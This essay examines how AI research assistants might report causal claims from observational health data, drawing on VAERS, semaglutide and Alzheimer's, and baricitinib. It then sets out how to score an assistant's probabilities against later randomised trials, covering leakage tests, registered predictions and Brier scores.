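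Hormone therapy shows how valuable a trial can be when millions of people already use a treatment. Joshua Roth and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the Women's Health Initiative trial of combined therapy had cost $260 million and returned about $37 billion, largely because many women stopped the therapy or never started it. In their model, this led to 126,000 fewer breast cancers and 76,000 fewer cases of cardiovascular disease, but also 263,000 more fractures.

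Even a feasible trial may be a poor test of the question. In a British trial that began in the late 1960s, researchers randomly assigned 1,445 male smokers to receive advice to quit or normal care. After 20 years, the men who got the advice had 11% less lung cancer, but chance could easily explain the difference. Many of the men advised to quit had kept smoking, and some of the others had quit. Anyone who trusted this small trial over all the observational evidence would have concluded that the case against smoking was weak.

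### The US government's AI tool for vaccine injury reports

The choice is harder when the evidence is much weaker than for smoking and both kinds of mistake can lead to deaths. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is developing a generative AI tool to analyse the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a database of health problems that people report after vaccination. According to HHS's 2024 inventory entry, *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, the tool was meant to help reviewers run one-off queries and get customised results. Development began in December 2023, and the department rated the tool as affecting neither rights nor safety.

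The 2025 inventory gave the tool a more ambitious purpose. It is meant to find patterns in the reports and generate hypotheses about the negative effects of vaccines, according to *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, an early 2026 *Wired* article reprinted by Mother Jones. The inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed.

Later announcements don't show whether that has changed. In March 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched a platform that displays VAERS reports in real time. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* describes it as AI-powered, but the FDA's announcement doesn't describe any AI features. On 8 October HHS announced measures on vaccine injuries. Aboulenein (2026), in *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, lists a clinic, proposed payments to doctors for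 filing reports, an update to VAERS, and a requirement that electronic health records capture problems after vaccination, but doesn't mention the AI tool.

Like the FDA's database of drug side effects, VAERS can't show how common a side effect is or what caused it. Anyone can file a report, nobody has to verify it first, and the database has no control group and no count of people vaccinated. If ten million people get a vaccine and an illness strikes one person in 10,000 each year, about 19 of them will fall ill within a week of the injection by coincidence. Their reports could look just like reports of a real side effect. *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults* (McCormick, 2026) describes a recent analysis with this limitation. Reports of hepatitis were more often serious in children than in adults, but the data can't show whether any vaccine raises the risk,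 and the analysis included reports coded as hepatitis even without a confirmed diagnosis.

Safety monitoring still needs such reports because trials are too small to find rare harms. A side effect that affects one person in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing among 10,000 vaccinated people. In the CIDRAP opinion piece *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott describes how VAERS detected a rare harm in 1999. Fifteen infants developed a bowel obstruction after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

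The pause was sensible in the United States, where rotavirus killed perhaps 20 to 60 children a year. Worldwide it killed around 440,000, almost all in poorer countries. For a child in those countries, the vaccine could well have been worth a risk of about one in 10,000, even if the risk was certainly real.

A tool that finds such signals sooner could therefore save lives, and the existing system, VAERS, has weaknesses. The BMJ's 2023 investigation *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?* found signs that staff were overwhelmed, weren't following up reports and were missing signals. An HHS spokesperson went much further, saying in KFF Health News' *What RFK Jr. Isn't Talking About* that VAERS and a second monitoring system were "designed to fail".

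Critics fear that officials will treat the tool's hypotheses as findings. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office. Leslie Lenert, who founded the CDC's informatics centre, told *Wired* that some people at the FDA already treat VAERS as "more than exploratory". The same article describes a memo in which Vinay Prasad, then the FDA's top vaccine official, reportedly blamed covid-19 vaccines for at least ten children's deaths without citing evidence. The deaths came from VAERS reports, and more than a dozen former FDA commissioners objected to the stricter rules he proposed. Paying doctors to file reports would also give the tool more patterns to find, because it will, according to Scott, raise the number of recorded injuries even if actual injuries don't rise.

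The critics' concern is well founded, but it is mainly about what happens after the tool produces a hypothesis. Checking a hypothesis against medical records that include unvaccinated people takes fairly little work, so it can be worth doing even when the hypothesis is unlikely to be true. Advising parents to skip a measles vaccine would need far stronger evidence, because measles is dangerous and no other product prevents it as well. Each hypothesis should therefore come with the number of cases expected by coincidence and the comparison that would test it. However, Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, expects many false alerts that skilled people will need to follow up, and the CDC has lost many staff. If the tool generates more hypotheses than reviewers can check, it could delay the discovery of a real harm.

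### Three policies for an assistant

An assistant could withhold causal claims based on unrandomised data, report them with a probability, or recommend what to do. The table shows each policy's expected yearly loss compared with the best decision, for a million users of the cream and a million users of the drug (with no substitute). Losses are measured in cases of serious illness or their equivalent.

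| Policy | Cream | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the claim, so nobody changes anything | 250 | 0 |
| Report the 30%, and users weigh it correctly | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend avoiding anything that may be harmful | 0 | 500 |

An assistant that withholds causal claims whenever the evidence is observational leaves users exposed to real harms they could easily avoid. In the 1950s, it would have told smokers only that the evidence against smoking was observational. It also doesn't tell users whether a causal link is 3% or 90% likely, which they need to know for any decision.

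Reporting a probability does best here, but only because the table assumes that the 30% is right and that people use it well. If the true probability for the cream were 3%, the loss from switching would be equivalent to only 20 cases a year. If the assistant wrongly put the drug's probability at 90%, patients who trusted it would stop, and the expected loss would be 500 cases a year. Users also need to know what they would give up, which they can't learn from a probability alone.

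Recommending action saves users that work, but a bad recommendation can do harm even when the finding behind it is correct. In October 1995 Britain's drug safety committee warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots, from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, although pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than those pills did. England and Wales had an estimated 13,000 extra abortions the following year.

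The assistant should report a probability by default and add the break-even probability when it knows the consequences of acting and of not acting. It can recommend action when the best decision is the same across every plausible probability, as it is for the cream at anything above 5%. To make such a recommendation about a medicine, it must know the patient's other options and what stopping would do. It must also check the causal claim first, since models often become less cautious when a user asks for advice. When the assistant can't estimate a probability, as with a cluster of VAERS reports that nobody has compared with a background rate, it should withhold the causal claim and recommend the study that would test it.

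## Scoring AI assistants against later randomised trials

If an assistant's probabilities are well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% chance will turn out to be true. The direct way to check is to compare its probabilities with the results of later trials. This is difficult, partly because a trial often tests something slightly different from the claim.

### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

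Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, treats type 2 diabetes by imitating the gut hormone GLP-1. *Associations of semaglutide with first-time diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used US health records to emulate seven target trials. Each compared people starting semaglutide with people starting another type of diabetes drug, matched on more than 50 characteristics. Over three years, semaglutide users had 40% to 70% fewer first diagnoses of Alzheimer's disease. The hazard ratio was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.51) compared with insulin and 0.59 (0.37 to 0.95) compared with other GLP-1 drugs.

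Two placebo-controlled trials of semaglutide in people with early Alzheimer's, EVOKE and EVOKE+, were already under way. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (Cummings, Atri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drug did not slow the disease in either trial. These results do not refute the findings from the records, because the two estimands differ in almost every respect other than the drug.

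| | Health records | EVOKE and EVOKE+ |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People with type 2 diabetes and no Alzheimer's diagnosis, average age 58 | 3,808 people with early symptoms and confirmed Alzheimer's, average age 72, of whom 14% had type 2 diabetes |
| Treatment | A first prescription for semaglutide | Semaglutide tablets, up to 14 mg a day |
| Comparison | A first prescription for another diabetes drug | Placebo |
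| Outcome | A first diagnosis of Alzheimer's in the records | Change in a score for memory and everyday functioning |
| Time | Up to three years | Two years for the main result |
| Result | Hazard ratios from 0.33 to 0.59 | Differences of −0.08 and 0.10 points |

The trials do refute the claim that semaglutide substantially slows Alzheimer's once symptoms have begun. Patients on placebo declined by 2.3 points in EVOKE and 2.1 in EVOKE+. At the most favourable ends of the confidence intervals, semaglutide would have reduced that decline by 0.35 and 0.17 points (about 15% and 8%). The trials were designed to detect a 20% reduction.

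The trials leave open whether semaglutide can prevent Alzheimer's in people with diabetes who have no symptoms. Cummings and colleagues offer several reasons why the drug might work in that group and not in their trials, including higher inflammation in people with diabetes and longer treatment in some studies of medical records. Longer treatment doesn't fit this study, which followed semaglutide users for less than three years on average and found a difference within the first 30 days.

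Widera (2025), in *Falsification periods seen with an immediate reduction in Alzheimer's disease with semaglutide*, points out that the groups seem to diverge almost immediately, possibly before some patients had taken a dose. Alzheimer's takes years to develop, so Widera considers residual confounding a more plausible explanation than a drug effect. The first few weeks serve as a negative control, much as the months before the flu season did in the vaccine study.

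There were also few Alzheimer's diagnoses. The three-year risk given for patients with an average age of 58 was 0.16%, which would mean only about 27 diagnoses among 17,000 semaglutide users. The study excluded people with an Alzheimer's diagnosis but not those with "unspecified dementia", who made up about 0.3% of the matched semaglutide and insulin groups, or roughly 50 people in each. Some of the "first diagnoses" may therefore have been more specific labels for dementia a doctor had already noticed.

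The trials also make the size of the effect in the records hard to believe. Most people who receive a diagnosis within three years probably already have the disease, so a drug that prevented half of those diagnoses would have to slow existing disease. In EVOKE and EVOKE+, the hazard ratios for progressing from mild impairment to dementia were 0.98 (0.85 to 1.14) and 0.96 (0.83 to 1.12).

A smaller or slower preventive effect is still possible. Cummings and colleagues cite a later emulation in 1.7 million patients that found a hazard ratio of 0.80 compared with other GLP-1 drugs, much closer to 1 than the earlier 0.59. They also cite a pooled analysis of three randomised trials in people with diabetes, in which those on GLP-1 drugs had about half as much dementia (0.47, 0.25 to 0.86). But researchers planned that analysis after the trials had ended, and the wide interval suggests it included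 only a few dozen cases of dementia.

The score for an assistant that had reported the finding from the records therefore depends on what it claimed. "Semaglutide will slow decline in people with early Alzheimer's" was false. "Semaglutide lowers the risk of a first Alzheimer's diagnosis in people with diabetes" remains unresolved, and only a prevention trial, which Wang and colleagues called for, could settle it. It would be unfair to count the second claim as false, but the score should reflect the strong evidence that the estimate was too large.

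### Baricitinib and covid-19

Baricitinib, an arthritis drug, is the best-known success. In January 2020 staff at the company BenevolentAI used a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, genes, proteins and diseases, to search for existing drugs that might treat covid-19. Software had extracted some of the links from published papers. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021) reports that the search returned 16 approved drugs that might both block the virus from entering cells and calm the immune system. The staff then judged which of the 16 would work at a normal dose and chose baricitinib.

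Randomised trials later confirmed that baricitinib saves lives among patients in hospital with COVID-19, but estimates of how much it reduces deaths kept changing. Early observational studies, whose comparisons included 20 to 78 treated patients, suggested a reduction of 40% to 95% or more. Eight trials of baricitinib and similar drugs, with 3,732 patients, found a 43% reduction. *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2022) then reported a 13% reduction in the much larger RECOVERY trial, which brought the average for all nine trials down to 20% (11% to 28%).

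A prediction that baricitinib would reduce deaths is true. A prediction that it would reduce them by at least a third would have looked true after eight trials, but false once the ninth was included.

This success is also weak evidence about how AI systems handle confounding, because BenevolentAI's staff reasoned from biology rather than from an association in patient records. The trials don't confirm all of that reasoning, because baricitinib might have worked only by calming the immune system, as steroids do, without blocking the virus.

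### Why two cases can't show calibration

Suppose an assistant had given both ideas a 60% chance of success in a trial. One succeeded and one failed, which would be unsurprising whether the right figure was 30%, 60% or 80%. Only a long series of predictions can show whether the assistant is well calibrated.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 review, calls baricitinib one of the clearest examples of an AI-assisted idea that reached clinical validation, and people keep citing it because it worked. Smith and colleagues mention another knowledge graph that produced a list of 41 drugs for covid-19. Steroids from the list helped patients and hydroxychloroquine generally didn't. As far as Smith and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had tested the rest in randomised trials, and nobody can calculate a success rate without those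 results.

### When the model already knows the result

The quickest way to collect many resolved claims is to use trials whose results are already known, but the model may have learned those results in training, a problem called leakage. A model trained on text from after March 2026, when the EVOKE paper came out, could give semaglutide a low chance of slowing Alzheimer's without any skill at judging health records. Leakage can also be indirect. A model that has never seen a trial report may have read a review or treatment guideline that reflects it. An agent with web access can also look up the answer.

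One way to detect leakage is to disguise a known problem and change its answer. In the 1970s, a US programme randomly assigned people to receive job training, and the training raised their average earnings in 1978 by $1,794. The economist Robert LaLonde used this experiment to test observational methods. He replaced the experiment's control group with people from two national surveys, who were much better off than the trainees. A simple comparison then suggests that training lowered earnings by $15,205 with one survey and by $8,498 with the other. An observational method must adjust for the differences between the groups and recover the $1,794.

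That figure, $1,794, appears in many papers and textbooks, so a model might repeat it from memory. Chou, Alexandre and colleagues tested for this in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), while evaluating an agent they had built at Netflix. They resampled the data, renamed the columns, and added money to the trainees' earnings or subtracted it from them. If they added $1,794 to every trainee's earnings, for example, the correct answer became $3,588, but a model repeating the figure from memory would still answer $1,794. When the model had the data in its prompt, its answers moved by about 80 cents for every dollar of change and were almost never very close to $1,794.

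Because the model was unlikely to be reciting the trial's result, the test could measure accuracy. The full agent, which runs a fixed set of statistical tools, had a median error of 19% (about $340) with the easier survey and 52% (about $930) with the harder one. When the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote its own analysis code, its error wasn't reliably below 100%, the error it would have made by answering zero. The agent's built-in critic didn't approve 19 of the 20 analyses with the harder survey, which was the right decision given the 52% error, because too few people in that survey resembled the trainees.

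The disguise is a good idea, but it suits only some tests. In the main comparison, people wrote the analysis plan, so the agent didn't have to work out which confounders mattered before estimating an effect. Disguising a medical question is also harder, because removing the names of the drug and the disease stops an assistant from reciting the trial result but also from using the medical knowledge it needs to recognise confounding.

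### Whether predictions depend on the treatment

A model can predict trial results fairly well without knowing anything about the treatment. For example, patients in trials for a given disease may usually improve by similar amounts, and a drug tends to differ more from placebo than from another active drug. In *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) tested how much of a model's accuracy comes from this kind of background knowledge.

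Koyun collected 7,207 registered trials with published results. In the main test, models predicted 878 differences between two groups of patients, taken from 655 trials that had posted results in 2023 or later. Each language model saw the trial's protocol twice, once in full and once with the names and descriptions of the treatments removed. The measure, called interventional skill, is:

interventional skill = 1 − (error with the treatment shown / error with it hidden)

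Error here means the average squared difference between the prediction and the result. In the table, a forecaster who always predicted the average result of earlier trials would get an error of 100.

| Model | Error, treatment shown | Error, treatment hidden | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 54 | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 71 | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
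| Llama 3.1 70B | 60 | 64 | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |
| Statistical model trained on the registry | 79 | 70 | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |

A model can score well on an ordinary leaderboard without being able to predict treatment effects. All four models beat the simple average, but the statistical model did better when it couldn't see the treatment. Even Claude Sonnet 5 removed 46% of the error without seeing the treatment, compared with 57% when it could.

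Sonnet 5 did make some use of the treatment. When Koyun swapped the two groups in the prompt, its prediction switched between benefit and harm in 86% of cases where it had predicted a noticeable difference. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy pill, made its predictions worse than hiding the drug did. The score of 0.20 may also understate the model's knowledge of treatments, because the rest of a protocol gives clues to the treatment. Haiku 4.5 correctly guessed the type of drug 45% of the time from protocols with the treatment removed.

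Leakage could inflate the score, however. Koyun couldn't check this for the Claude models, because almost no trials in the test came after their training data ended. Llama's training data end in December 2023, and 217 comparisons came from later trials. Its interventional skill was 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) on those and 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) on the rest. The difference is consistent with Llama having memorised some results, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

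The models were also overconfident. Sonnet 5's 90% intervals contained the true result only 70% of the time, and the smaller models' intervals 58% to 63%.

None of these models saw any observational data, so the test can't show whether they recognise confounding. A tester could adapt the method by asking an AI research assistant for a probability twice, once with the finding from the health records and once without it. Comparing the accuracy of the two sets of predictions would show whether the finding added anything to what the model could already predict.

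### Including claims that fail

A test also needs enough false claims. If 90% of its claims are true, an assistant that accepts everything scores 90%. Many tests of research agents use only published results that someone was able to reproduce. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) includes findings from the social and behavioural sciences that did not replicate as well as findings that did, so an agent can't do well on it by assuming that every published finding is right.

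But confounded associations can replicate too, as the one in the vitamin E cohorts probably did. A replication benchmark would then reward an agent for believing them. The original findings and the replications may also be in a model's training data.

### Registering predictions in advance

The most reliable protection against leakage is to make predictions before anyone knows the results. The RCT-DUPLICATE team did this for CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, and an assistant's developer could do it for many more trials. A public registry would store each prediction with its date, so that nobody could change or delete it. Each entry would state a probability and a claim specific enough for a trial to settle, including the event and the deadline. It would also name the system, including the model version, its tools and whether it could search the web. If the matching trial already exists, the entry should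 give its registration number. Otherwise, it should give a rule for choosing the trial, such as the first trial of this drug in these patients to report at least 400 deaths.

The developer would have to register every prediction in the test, including the unlikely ones, because otherwise it could register hundreds and publicise only the best. If the matching trial isn't named in advance, someone who hasn't seen the probability should decide whether a new trial fits the rule. For example, someone who knew the assistant had given the semaglutide claim a 90% probability might be tempted to say that EVOKE didn't count.

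The Brier score is a simple way to grade the probabilities. For each claim, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The table shows scores for an assistant and a base-rate forecaster on three invented claims. The forecaster gives every claim a 33% chance, which is about the rate at which trials confirmed significant findings from the cancer registry.

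| A trial will find that... | Assistant's probability | Did it? | Assistant's score | Base-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A cuts deaths by more than 10% | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.33 − 1)² = 0.45 |
| Supplement B cuts fractures by more than 10% | 30% | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 | (0.33 − 0)² = 0.11 |
| Drug C cuts strokes by more than 10% | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.33 − 0)² = 0.11 |
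| Average | | | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The assistant scores better because it gave drug A a high probability. If it had given drug C 95% instead of 60%, its average would have been 0.34, worse than answering 50% every time. Confident mistakes worsen the Brier score sharply, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real belief. If the true chance is 60%, answering 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, but answering 90% gives 0.33.

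Testers need to compare the assistant with a forecaster that always gives the base rate. If a third of claims turn out to be true and this forecaster always answers 33%, it is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between two claims. If the assistant can't beat it, the assistant's analysis has added nothing. The right base rate depends on the kind of claim, so testers should fix it in advance. Koyun cites research that puts the chance of a new treatment doing better than an established one in a trial at close to 50%.

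Human experts should predict the same trials, with the same information and by the same date. This would show whether the assistant adds anything to the advice people can already get. But experts may not be hard to beat, since the studies Koyun cites found them only modestly good at forecasting results.

### Selection, delay and noise

Even a carefully registered test can only score claims that someone runs a trial on. Suppose an assistant reports 1,000 findings and gives each a 60% chance of success. Funders run trials of the 30 that look most promising for other reasons, and 24 succeed. The assistant seems too cautious, because 80% of its tested claims came true. But if only 10% of the other 970 are true, it was far too confident overall, and its score would not show this.

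Ideally, funders would test a random sample of claims, but this is realistic only for cheap trials, such as sending reminder letters to half of a clinic's patients. It would be easier to have the assistant predict the result of every registered trial in a field, whether or not the idea came from its own search. It then couldn't be graded only on a favourable selection of its claims. Sponsors would still choose which trials to run, so the score would apply to the kinds of ideas they consider worth testing, and not to a broad search through health records.

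Delay is a more practical problem. Screening for EVOKE and EVOKE+ began in May 2021, and the full results appeared in March 2026. A developer replaces its models many times in five years, so by the time an assistant can be scored against the results, nobody uses it any more. The score may still help in judging methods that the newer system shares, such as calibration with negative controls.

Trials can also give wrong results. Suppose half of all tested treatments work, and a trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant benefit from a treatment that works and a 2.5% chance of finding one from a treatment that doesn't. A forecaster who knew which treatments work should answer 80% for those and 2.5% for the others, and would still get an average Brier score of about 0.09, so nobody should expect an assistant to score close to zero. Requiring a large trial, or combining all the trials that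 report by the deadline, reduces the noise, as the baricitinib example shows.

### How many resolved claims are enough

Suppose an assistant's prediction counts as right if it gave more than 50% to an event that happened or less than 50% to one that didn't. Its developer says it is right 80% of the time, and a sceptic says 60%. Ten claims are too few to settle which of them is correct, because an assistant that is right 60% of the time still has a 17% chance of getting at least eight right.

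About 36 claims resolved by later trials are enough to distinguish an assistant with a true accuracy of 60% from one with a true accuracy of 80%. If passing requires at least 27 correct predictions, the first will pass only 4.5% of the time and the second 83% of the time. This assumes that the claims are independent. Thirty-six predictions about GLP-1 drugs would provide much less information, since one mistaken belief about those drugs could affect them all.

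Testers need roughly 65 resolved claims per assistant to distinguish an assistant with 80% accuracy from one with 60% when each has predicted different trials. Checking calibration requires even more claims. If 36 claims all had a stated probability of 70%, the share that came true would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the test couldn't distinguish 70% from 80%. Reducing the margin to five points would take more than 300 claims with a stated probability of 70%.

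Reaching even 36 would take a much larger effort than the RCT-DUPLICATE team's seven advance predictions, probably with several organisations contributing to one registry.

### Faster substitutes

Using trials that have finished but not yet reported is the best way to shorten the wait for results, perhaps from years to months. The patients' outcomes are already fixed, but the results aren't public, so a model can't have learned them from published text. The predictions must be made before any press release, since companies often announce the main result long before the paper appears, and nobody with access to the unpublished data should take part.

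Many of these trials won't report on time. Koyun notes that sponsors post results for only a minority of trials whose results are due. If sponsors are slower to publish disappointing results, the first results to arrive will make optimistic assistants look good. The testers should therefore set one date for scoring, publish the number of trials still missing, and calculate how the ranking would change if all the missing trials had failed.

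Another option is to test a frozen model, without web access, on trials published after its training data ended. This gives results immediately and can cover hundreds of trials, but it only works if the model is old enough that many trials have been published since. It also relies on the developer's stated cutoff date, which may be wrong if the model had further training on newer text. Koyun's 217 later comparisons appear to be free of this problem, but were too few to give a clear answer.

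Other substitutes test only part of the job. Disguised data such as LaLonde's can test whether an assistant estimates an effect correctly once it has a plan. Negative controls provide hundreds of questions with a known answer, but the answer is always "no effect", so an assistant could get a perfect score by giving that answer every time. Developers can run these tests whenever they change a system and keep the registered predictions for the slower test of whether the system's probabilities match trial results.

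A developer could start with 100 trials that have finished but not yet reported results. If 40 of them report by the scoring date, the developer will have enough results to distinguish 80% accuracy from 60%, but far too few to check whether claims the assistant rated 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time.
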